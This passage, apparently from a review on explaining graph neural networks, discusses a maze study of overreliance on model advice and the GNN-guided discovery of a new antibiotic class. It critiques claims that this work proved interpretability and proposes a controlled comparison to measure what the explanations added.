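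Explanations may help more when people can check them easily. Chaszczewicz cites a 2023 experiment in which people had to find the reachable exit of a maze with advice from a model. Explanations that showed the suggested path made them less likely to rely too much on the model. A path is easier to check than a list of scores because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. Chaszczewicz doubts that the result extends beyond such simple tasks.

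### A new class of antibiotics

In drug discovery, laboratory tests can check what an explanation suggests. Wong and colleagues, in *Nature*, used explanations of GNNs to look for new kinds of antibiotic. According to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured the antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells of 39,312 compounds, then used groups of GNNs to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses, to search promising molecules for the substructures behind the predictions. A substructure that several promising molecules share suggests a whole class of compounds to test, not just the individual molecules that a list of scores would provide.

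*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that the search led to a new structural class of compounds that acts against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and worked in infected mice. The graph explanations were useful here, but the researchers did not have to trust them. A misleading substructure would have wasted laboratory time, but tests would still have shown that the compound was inactive.

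The laboratory tests confirmed the predictions that these compounds would work. They also give the substructure some support as a chemical hypothesis, since compounds that contain it turned out to be active. But as with the marked groups in MUTAG, they do not show that the GNNs relied on the substructure rather than on another feature that tends to accompany it. To test the explanation, researchers would need to alter only the substructure and check whether the GNNs' predictions change.

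*Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* therefore overstates the results when it says they proved that such models can be interpretable. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the approach a significant advance over black-box discovery and contrasts it with halicin, an antibiotic that Stokes and colleagues found with deep learning but without an explanation. But halicin is also structurally unusual, since its similarity to known antibiotics is only about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so explanations are not necessary for finding structurally unusual antibiotics.

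To measure what the explanations added, researchers would need to compare two groups of compounds with equally high predicted activity, one chosen for its substructures and the other without considering them. If more compounds in the first group killed bacteria, the explanations would have improved the search. Neither review cites such a comparison to support its praise.
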